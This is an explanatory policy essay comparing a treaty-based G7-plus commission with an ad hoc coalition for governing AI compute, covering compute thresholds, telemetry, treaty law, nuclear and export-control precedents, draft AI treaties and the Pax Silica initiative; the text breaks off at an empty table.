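# Governing AI compute: a G7-plus treaty body or an ad hoc coalition?

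## Compute, thresholds and the two kinds of institution

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. This power comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Governments already practise compute governance nationally. The United States requires licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of compute to train. No shared institution yet sets compute limits for a group of states, punishes those who break them and keeps records of who complies.

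One candidate for that role is a commission that the G7 countries and some other states would create by treaty, with its own powers, staff and voting rules. The other is an ad hoc coalition, in which like-minded governments agree politically on what to do and each carries it out under its own law. No government has publicly proposed a G7-plus compute treaty, so the comparison has to rely on the two designs and on older regimes that resemble them.

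### Why governments can reach compute

AI models are built from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on the fact that chips are physical. Large concentrations of chips are detectable because they use a lot of power and sit in industrial buildings that need permits and a grid connection. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which was large at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and storage. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can cut off other users, if necessary by unplugging it. They are quantifiable because inspectors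 can count them and each type has a known speed. Finally, very few firms can make them. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML sells. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) finds this supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear goods, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

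Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such control has limits. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another plant. Finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing, and most large data centres hold general-purpose machines. Running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute even to train. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, and training spread over many sites would be harder to spot. Belfield concedes that institutions built on compute would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. A compute regime can therefore plausibly cover the largest training runs and data centres, but not AI in general.

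### Training runs, thresholds and telemetry

A training run is the computation that turns data into a model by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. For the largest systems, it takes months. Its size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak, so the 20,000-chip cluster above would need about two months at full speed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

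A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. It can apply to a training run, a data centre or a single chip. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for training runs and, for data centres with fast internal networking, 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. US export controls use thresholds based on chip performance.

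Compute thresholds seldom ban anything outright. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes them as an initial filter for picking out models that deserve testing and oversight. Compute is only a proxy for risk, but regulators can know it before a model exists, whereas capabilities are often discovered afterwards. The international proposals the paper reviews start at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, mostly lower than national law, and some have several tiers. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released in 2023, would have fallen just below the ban, so only the joint laboratory could have trained it.

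Telemetry here means data from chips, data centres and suppliers that shows where chips are, who controls them and how they are used. Much of it already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud companies' billing and usage records as usable today. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work by its power draw and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Nobody has yet built a working prototype of an on-chip counter that logs every operation and is secure against tampering. For now, legal thresholds rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check them. Telemetry is also sensitive, because records of who is computing how much, and where, can expose commercial and military plans.

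### Three powers, and what it means to own one

The choice of institution matters because of three powers: deciding where a threshold lies, penalizing violators, and receiving and keeping the monitoring data. An institution can hold each power or only advise on its use. It holds a power if its decisions take effect without a further decision by anyone else.

Suppose a body of twelve states votes to raise the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the body has the authority to set the threshold, the new one binds all twelve states, including any that voted against it. If the body only advises, the vote is a recommendation that each government decides separately whether to adopt, and a developer may face the old threshold in one country and the new one in another.

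A sanction is a measure that governments impose to punish a violation, such as a stop on chip deliveries, loss of access to cloud computing, a fine, a trade penalty or suspension of voting rights. Neither kind of institution could carry out these sanctions itself, except for suspending voting rights, because it would have no customs officers or chip factories. An institution therefore has the power to sanction if its findings oblige its members to act. An advisory body only reports its findings, and each member government decides whether and how to respond.

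An institution that owns telemetry requires companies or governments to report to it, stores the data and controls who sees it. If the institution is advisory, national agencies keep the raw records and pass on summaries, perhaps in a format it recommends.

A treaty is neither sufficient nor necessary for an institution's decisions to become binding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, rests on a treaty, its Statute. Every member has one vote in the agency's General Conference, but the IAEA Statute generally limits the Conference to discussing matters within the Statute and making recommendations to member states or to the smaller Board of Governors. By contrast, a numerical threshold that ministers agree on informally becomes binding law for companies as soon as a government writes it into its export regulations.

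### Treaty and political commitment

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document with any title can therefore be a treaty if the states consented to be bound by it. States can consent by signature alone, but for important treaties they usually do so by ratification, a separate formal act that follows signature and often needs domestic approval. A state becomes a party only when it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. It must then perform the treaty in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*.

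A political commitment lacks that legal force. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is now drafting conclusions on such texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explains on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee that the provisional definition covers written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" deliberately, since a non-binding text may still have legal relevance, for instance in interpreting a treaty, and may have binding effects under a participant's own law. An ad hoc coalition works entirely through those domestic effects, because the governments' promise to one another is not legally binding but the licensing rules each government adopts bind its exporters.

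Diplomats word treaties and less-than-treaty instruments differently. The Australian foreign ministry (DFAT) guidance *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* tells officials to write "will" where a treaty has "shall", and "participant" instead of "party". Under its model memorandum, which takes effect on signature, participants settle disputes through consultation, never through a tribunal.

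Ratification takes time and requires votes. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators, according to a UK Parliament factsheet comparing national practice. The British government has no duty even to notify its own legislature of political commitments, according to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure. This makes political commitments quicker but gives them less democratic backing. Some treaties take effect quickly, though. A UN conference approved the IAEA's Statute in 1956, and the eighteen ratifications it required had brought it into force by 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA.

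A treaty can also create an organisation with legal personality, meaning that the law treats it as an actor separate from its members. Such a body can sign contracts, employ staff and own an archive. The IAEA Statute has articles on staff, finance, and privileges and immunities. Privileges and immunities shield an organisation from national courts and officials. This could matter a great deal for telemetry, because without that protection a secretariat's files are subject to the law of its host country. A coalition can have a secretariat too, but it normally borrows one housed in a ministry or an existing organisation.

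Treaties and coalitions differ less in their exit terms than one might expect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, allows a party to leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Australia's non-binding model memorandum provides for six months' notice. Leaving a treaty is also a real option. Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT in November 2026, as Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The legal difference lies in the period before exit takes effect. If a treaty party stops complying during that period, it breaches international law and other states can invoke the breach, whereas a coalition member that does so disappoints its partners but breaks no legal obligation.

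### What the G7 is

The G7 is a yearly forum of seven industrialised democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The forum began in 1975 with six countries, and Canada joined a year later. Russia took part from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over its annexation of Crimea. The G7 has no charter, and the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) describes it as having no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. The presidency passes to a different country every January, and that country hosts the summit, pays for the work and decides which outsiders to invite.

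The G7 therefore cannot itself hold any of the three powers, but its members can still act together. According to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, they have imposed coordinated sanctions on Russia, including a bar on Russian banks dealing in dollars and euros. The 2026 summit at Évian ended without a joint communiqué for the second year running, according to the same backgrounder.

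"G7-plus" means the G7 countries and other states they invite to join them. There are also proposals, unrelated to AI, to enlarge the group and give it more structure. Kirton (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry to add Australia, South Korea and perhaps Spain, and to create a permanent secretariat. The G7 has also launched separate institutions both with a founding treaty (the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development) and without one (the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering).

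### The two designs

In their pure forms the designs differ as follows.

| | Treaty commission | Ad hoc coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The commission votes, and the result binds every member | Members agree on a number, and each decides whether to enact it |
| Imposing costs on violators | A finding by the commission obliges members to act | Each government acts, or not, through its own export controls and penalties |
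| Holding monitoring data | The commission's secretariat receives and stores it | National agencies keep it and share what they choose |
| Membership | States that consent to be bound, usually by ratifying | States that the participants invite |
| Voting | The treaty fixes the rule, which can be a majority | Usually consensus, so any member can block a joint decision, though others may still act alone |
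| Exit | Notice under the withdrawal clause, with duties until it expires | At will, though a text may ask for notice |

The left-hand column shows a strong treaty. Negotiators could easily produce a weaker one, with a consensus rule and only advisory powers. Majority voting does have a precedent in the IAEA's General Conference, which decides most questions by simple majority but requires a two-thirds majority for some, including amending the Statute and suspending a member's privileges.

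Many published proposals combine features of both kinds of institution. Belfield would leave regulation to national governments, have an international agency certify their regimes, and let only certified states import advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty to fix the threshold and the duty to audit, but would have a network of national AI safety institutes oversee the audits and have authority to pause development. Under a framework convention, states first sign a binding but general text, then negotiate detailed protocols. Since the three powers can be separated, states could also put the threshold under a treaty and leave sanctions to each government, or pool telemetry before agreeing on anything else.

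### The precedents

Most of the evidence on how such arrangements work comes from six regimes. Two of them, the IAEA and the NPT, are based on treaties. The other four are groups of supplier states that coordinate politically and act through national export licensing.

- The IAEA runs safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
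- The NPT, in force since 5 March 1970 according to a chronology from ABC17 News, commits parties without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards.
- The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting states formed after India's nuclear test of 1974, agrees guidelines for nuclear exports by consensus.
- CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, aligned the Western embargo on strategic goods for the Soviet bloc from around 1950 until 1994.
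- The Wassenaar Arrangement followed CoCom in 1996 with a wider membership, Russia included, and keeps common control lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries themselves set up in 1987, limits exports of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

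## The case for a treaty commission

Supporters of a treaty commission worry mainly about cheating. A government that limits training runs gives up a possible lead in AI, and it cannot easily check that its partners are holding back too. If it suspects they will cheat, it has a reason to cheat first. Supporters think a treaty, unlike a political promise, can ease this fear.

### Why a binding promise might hold

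The standard theory here comes from *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. They call an agreement hard law when it is legally binding and precisely worded and gives an outside body authority to interpret and apply it. An agreement becomes softer as it weakens on any of these counts. A state that breaks a hard commitment faces worse consequences, because its reputation for keeping its word suffers, other states can lawfully retaliate, and precise wording makes the violation difficult to explain away. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect hard law to be most useful where cooperation brings large gains but cheating is tempting, harmful and difficult to detect, as in arms control.

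Suppose a state gains G from a secret training run, has a probability p of being caught, and faces a penalty C if caught. Complying is in its interest only if p × C is greater than G. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain, but if it is one in two, just over twice the gain is enough. A treaty can raise p through inspections, and it can raise C by making a broken promise a breach of law. The higher p is the more distinctive benefit, because states that control the chip supply can already make C large by stopping deliveries, without a treaty.

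Foreign inspectors may enter a data centre only if the state where it stands consents, and a treaty can secure that consent in advance. The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Once the treaty's council approved a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, the host state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Each country would have to accept up to twenty such visits a year.

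The model for a treaty commission is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which also shows how a treaty between states can be applied to private companies. Scher and colleagues note that after the United States ratified it, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department wrote regulations for firms. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and governments seem reluctant to accuse each other so openly. Routine inspections, which require no accusation, have a better record. The United States and the Soviet Union's successors carried out hundreds in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

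Supporters also argue that a treaty gives smaller members a real say. The Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, is not in the G7. In a coalition that works by consensus, the Dutch government could block a joint text but could not bind the United States. In a commission that decides by majority, it would vote on decisions that the United States had to follow. That could make it easier for the government to tell ASML to forgo sales.

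Finally, a treaty binds the state, whichever party governs it. President Biden's reporting thresholds for training runs did not last beyond his presidency, whereas the NPT has stayed in force under ten US presidents. Even if a government leaves a treaty, any laws passed to carry it out stay in force until the legislature repeals them.

### What the proposed bodies could order

Published proposals differ widely in how much power they would give an international body. Scholefield and colleagues outline a conditional AI safety treaty, which would let developers exceed a compute threshold only if their models passed audits. MIRI's draft treaty would ban large training runs outright. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closely related to MIRI's draft and sets nearly the same limits, but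 has very different voting rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "compute pause button", a set of hardware, tracking and legal controls that could together stop training above a threshold. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its proposal, *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, for Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7.

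| Proposal | Body | Who votes | What it may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of national AI safety institutes | No voting rule given | A pause in developing a model, which states must enforce |
| Scher and colleagues | Executive Council and Coalition Technical Body | The US and China, by consensus | Pauses in training, inspections, surrender of hardware |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | International Superintelligence Agency | All parties in a conference; 15 states in a council, mostly by majority | Pauses in training, inspections |
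| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No single body; one option is a Global AI Oversight Council | No voting rule given | Chip thresholds and control lists, which national agencies apply |
| Centre for Future Generations | International Compute Governance Consortium | Member states govern jointly; no voting rule given | Reports from owners of large clusters |

MIRI's draft is a treaty text, although it calls its parties "the coalition". It imposes duties on "Parties" and has provisions for entry into force and withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention, an agreement's name doesn't affect whether it is a treaty. The draft describes a treaty commission with two voting members.

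The United States and China would have great power. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it could start. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The Coalition Technical Body, the permanent staff under a Director-General, could pause a run that showed worrying capabilities and temporarily change the thresholds in an emergency. No one could move AI chips without its approval. The Executive Council, which would start with only the United States and China as members, could veto any of the staff's decisions. If it found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forceful action.

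Other parties could ask for inspections and suggest amendments, but they would have no vote on either. The council's members could amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing among themselves. Scher and colleagues defend this because it reflects where power over AI lies, and argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when few states have to consent. They leave room for more council members.

In the sister text, every party has one vote in a yearly conference, which sets overall policy and elects ten of the council's fifteen members. The other five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but without a veto. A simple majority could send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre over the objections of both governments. This is much closer to what supporters promise smaller states, which also makes it harder to imagine Washington or Beijing signing it. Judging by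 the two drafts, small states and great powers seem to need opposite voting rules to find a treaty appealing.

Scholefield and colleagues avoid that choice by relying on experts. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold. They would examine models during development, with access to the models' inner workings, and could require developers to present a structured argument that the risks were acceptably low. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. But Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what happens when institutes disagree. If the British institute judged an American model too dangerous and its American counterpart did not, the outcome would presumably depend on the US government, since each state would enforce a pause on its own territory.

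The pause button could work through either kind of institution. In one version, each chip would carry a licence for a fixed number of operations and stop or slow down when the licence ran out, so whoever issued the licences could halt training by not renewing them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let either a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. They would also let either a treaty organisation or a coordinated group of chip-producing states track chipmaking equipment. For export controls, they suggest a council convened under the G7, the OECD or the UN, with national agencies still deciding on each licence. But they think voluntary measures will not be enough in the end, because the economic and political rewards for defecting are too great. They see softer arrangements as a transition.

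The Centre for Future Generations proposal is the only one written specifically for the G7, and the body it describes, a consortium open to all countries, would be the weakest. Its Global Compute Registry would require owners of large clusters to report each cluster's location, capacity and changes of ownership, and to verify and report who was using it and for what. It would also define thresholds for high-risk training and write standards for responsible use. It would have no power to punish anyone, though the think tank hopes it would lead to a later organisation that controlled access to compute. The published designs with the strongest powers are not G7-plus designs, and both Scher and colleagues and Scholefield and colleagues consider China's participation essential.

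### Slow ratification

The most common objection is that treaties take too long. The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, twenty months later. START I was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation. It then took more than three years to enter into force, in 1994, partly because the Soviet Union broke up in between.

The first binding international treaty on AI has not moved quickly either. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have to ratify it before it takes effect. The EU, one of the main signatories, signed on the first day. Nine months later, on 3 June 2025, the European Commission was still asking member governments to approve the EU's ratification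 (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025), even though the convention sets no compute limits.

Delays like these matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that pace, the largest training run would grow about twelvefold in the twenty months the NPT took to enter into force. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After a twenty-month delay, a developer could therefore match a model from the day of signature with about a sixth of the compute. A commission with power to revise the threshold could correct an outdated number but could not undo training that had already happened.

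Defenders can answer that ratification does not have to be slow, as the IAEA's Statute showed. The Vienna Convention also allows states to apply a treaty provisionally, before ratification, if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995.

Provisional application solves much of the timing problem, but it somewhat weakens the argument for treaties. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party. A provisional commitment is therefore easier to abandon than a ratified treaty. Provisional application also cannot give a government powers it lacks under domestic law. If officials need a new law to send inspectors into a private data centre, they still have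 to wait for the legislature to pass it.

The United States could also move faster by using an agreement that binds it under international law without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Either the president must have authority to conclude the agreement, or Congress must approve it by ordinary majorities, as it did the 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms. Agreements that rest on the president's authority alone are the quickest, but they lack the congressional support that might make a later president hesitate to leave.

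Defenders could also begin with a narrow treaty, perhaps covering only a registry of large clusters and advance notice of large training runs, and leave bans and penalties for later. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas that a framework convention should name its future protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating each. That might keep negotiations from ending with a vague first text. A narrow treaty would be easier to sign and could start building a shared record of where the chips are, but it would do little to stop dangerous training until the later protocols arrived. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to their own agreement, starting with a joint US-Chinese declaration, information sharing and advance notice of large training runs. However, governments could take most of these first steps without a treaty.

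### Shallow treaties

Another objection is that a binding treaty may impose few duties on its members. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote international cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds the aim of widening access to AI technologies and services. The ministry's summary mentions no specific duties for members, compute limits, inspections or penalties.

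TNW reported in *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that analysts see WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. Its founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and many African and Asian states. On 9 November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had become the first country to ratify the treaty and that WAICO now had 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 of Xinhua (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. China had taken less than four months to ratify. The spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on helping countries of the global South build their own AI capacity.

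If its duties are as general as the summary suggests, an agreement like this is, in Abbott and Snidal's terms, soft law in treaty form. WAICO attracted members quickly, but it seems to require little of them, so it is weak support for the reply that treaties can be fast. A treaty that opened data centres to foreign inspectors would probably meet much more resistance.

Defenders can point out that a treaty's drafters choose how much it demands. The 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention accept inspections of their chemical plants. Broader evidence on treaties partly supports this reply. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties have mostly Failed to Produce their Intended Effects*, which found better results for treaties that dealt with trade or finance and for those with enforcement mechanisms. A compute treaty could have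 both features, because its main penalty would be to stop the trade in chips. These findings are a reason to prefer a strong treaty to a weak one, but they are not evidence that governments would sign a strong one.

### American opposition

The United States, home to Nvidia and most leading AI developers, currently rejects global AI rules. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the country opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US government had taken a similar position in July, when it argued at a UN meeting on AI that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs, according to TNW. In Shenzhen, President Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI security risks. According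 to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account does not describe any specific mechanism the two leaders agreed on.

A G7-plus commission would not be global, so its supporters could present it as an alliance of friendly states that Washington helps to lead, which might soften the objection to "global" rules. The objection to rules that restrain AI development would remain, because a binding compute limit would fall most heavily on American companies. Without the United States, the commission could still set limits for developers in Europe and Japan, but it would miss most of the largest training runs.

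Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They want a text ready for when leaders are alarmed enough to act. Scholefield and colleagues expect that governments may respond only after AI has caused concrete harm, and they recommend mandatory incident reporting so that such harm becomes visible. Opinion could change quickly after a serious accident, and having a draft and tested inspection methods would then save negotiators months. This is a good argument for preparing a treaty now, but it gives no reason to expect one during the current US administration. Governments that want limits sooner need something that works without a treaty.

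## The case for an ad hoc coalition

Supporters of a coalition point to the powers that governments already have. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands can each refuse to license exports of chips or chipmaking machines under existing laws. If they refuse the same buyers, they can cut those buyers off from much of the world's supply without a treaty or a joint secretariat.

These three governments have already acted together in this way. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and coordinated the controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in September. That was eleven months after the US restrictions, while ratifying the NPT took nearly twice as long.

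If governments can adopt a policy quickly, they can also undo it quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for licences to buy AI compute. The Trump administration withdrew it within months.

### Why states choose informal bodies

Duncan Snidal, whose work with Kenneth Abbott supports the argument for binding law, also helped to develop the theory of informal cooperation. In *Organization without Delegation*, Felicity Vabulas and Snidal (2013) use the term "informal intergovernmental organisation" for a body whose members share an explicit purpose and meet regularly, but which has no founding treaty or independent secretariat. The G7 is a standard example.

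Vabulas and Snidal argue that states often choose this form deliberately, rather than because they failed to agree on a treaty. It suits governments that need to act fast, face a crisis or great uncertainty, or want to keep control of decisions and information. A formal organisation suits them better when they need firm commitments, collective oversight, or permanent staff to do routine work for years.

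Some features of compute governance favour a coalition. A sensible threshold may be out of date a year later, and governments will hesitate to give a foreign secretariat records of who is running which cluster. Other features favour a treaty body, because the temptation to cheat is strong and inspecting data centres is routine work that needs permanent staff. The theory therefore supports a coalition most clearly for the first phase, and for tasks national officials already do, such as updating export-control lists.

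Supporters also expect a small group to agree on stricter rules than a large one. Suppose ten governments are negotiating the compute threshold above which a training run needs a licence. Four want 10²⁵ FLOP, four want 10²⁶, and two would accept nothing below 10²⁷. If all ten have to agree, the threshold will be 10²⁷. The four strictest could instead adopt 10²⁵ among themselves straight away. A treaty with majority voting could in theory impose a lower threshold on everyone, but the two governments holding out for 10²⁷ would probably refuse to ratify the treaty.

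Developers in the four strict countries could still move to one of the other six. The four governments could prevent this only if they controlled something the other six needed. If their countries made most of the world's advanced chips, for example, they could allow sales only to data centres that observed the 10²⁵ threshold. Supporters of an ad hoc coalition therefore want to choose members based on what they control.

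### Chips as an incentive

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, developed this idea in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to make three linked commitments. They would regulate frontier AI (the most capable systems) at home and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also stop outsiders from undercutting these efforts, using measures such as restrictions on AI chip exports and access to cloud computing.

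Each commitment makes the others easier to keep. A government that regulates its own developers fears losing business to countries with laxer rules, and export controls reduce that fear by denying those countries the chips. Controls alone would give the excluded countries a strong reason to build their own supply chain, so the coalition also offers them a share of the benefits. A country outside the group should want to join if it values access to chips and AI services more than the freedom to develop AI without restrictions. The offer loses value as other suppliers catch up. Members could carry out all three commitments under national law, though a treaty could contain them too.

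Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a related proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Under what he calls an "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported its aims. Amodei hopes its adversaries would eventually find it better to accept this offer than to keep competing.

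The two proposals use the same chokepoints for different purposes. O'Keefe's coalition would restrain its own developers as well as outsiders. Amodei's strategy depends on members building powerful AI faster than their rivals, so a strict cap on members' training runs would work against it, at least until they had a secure lead. Governments that cite both essays in favour of a coalition would still have to decide whether to limit compute or only control who has it.

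### The proposals at Évian

The G7 discussed a coalition of this kind at its summit in Évian, France, in June 2026. On the last day, the leaders had lunch with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada supported the idea. Hassabis wanted a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies.

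Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum for testing advanced models and agreeing standards for them. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). Chris Lehane, who also works for OpenAI and so is not a neutral observer, told reporters that governments and companies were "coalescing" around the forum. He hoped that common standards would help countries keep their access to the leading models.

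Access was urgent because days earlier a US order had led Anthropic to shut down two of its models worldwide. iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* that the leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". Emmanuel Macron, the French president and the summit's host, favoured a platform for democracies. He said afterwards that he expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*.

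Together, these ideas resemble O'Keefe's bargain, with access to models in place of chips. Countries that accept common standards could expect to keep using American AI. This gives smaller governments a concrete reason to join, but it leaves the United States in control of that access.

Little of this became policy at the summit, and Constantin reports no binding commitments. According to Bitter, the leaders agreed to share data, to support impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models, and to exchange information through the G7's existing group of cyber experts. None of these measures limits compute. Ministers were due to take the work further in September, but it is unclear whether they met or decided anything.

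### Pax Silica

One coalition, Pax Silica, already has members and texts. It is a US initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. The first seven signatories, on 12 December 2025, were the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By August 2026 there were 25, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

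Washington has recruited members largely for what they can contribute. Helberg described "a coalition of capable partners" in a talk at the Hudson Institute in January 2026, and promised working groups that would draw on each country's expertise. The Atlantic Council notes that Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has critical minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and capital to invest.

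But the governments with the most valuable assets do not always sign. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first summit but remained a non-signing partner despite repeated American requests to sign. Taiwan, home of TSMC, also took part without signing. The EU signed later, but its national governments issue export licences, so the Dutch government still controls ASML's exports.

The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, contains almost no obligations. The signatories "affirm", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and the word "shall" never appears. They say they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on protecting sensitive technology, so those policies remain national. The text mentions compute only once, in a list of areas where members might work together.

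In June 2026, 35 countries, not all of them members of Pax Silica, signed a statement on AI opportunity. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In November, a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is more specific about what members want to protect.

Early press reports differed on the size of this smaller group. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gave nine governments. The State Department's release, as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), lists ten: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE.

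| Text | Signatories | Main content |
|---|---|---|
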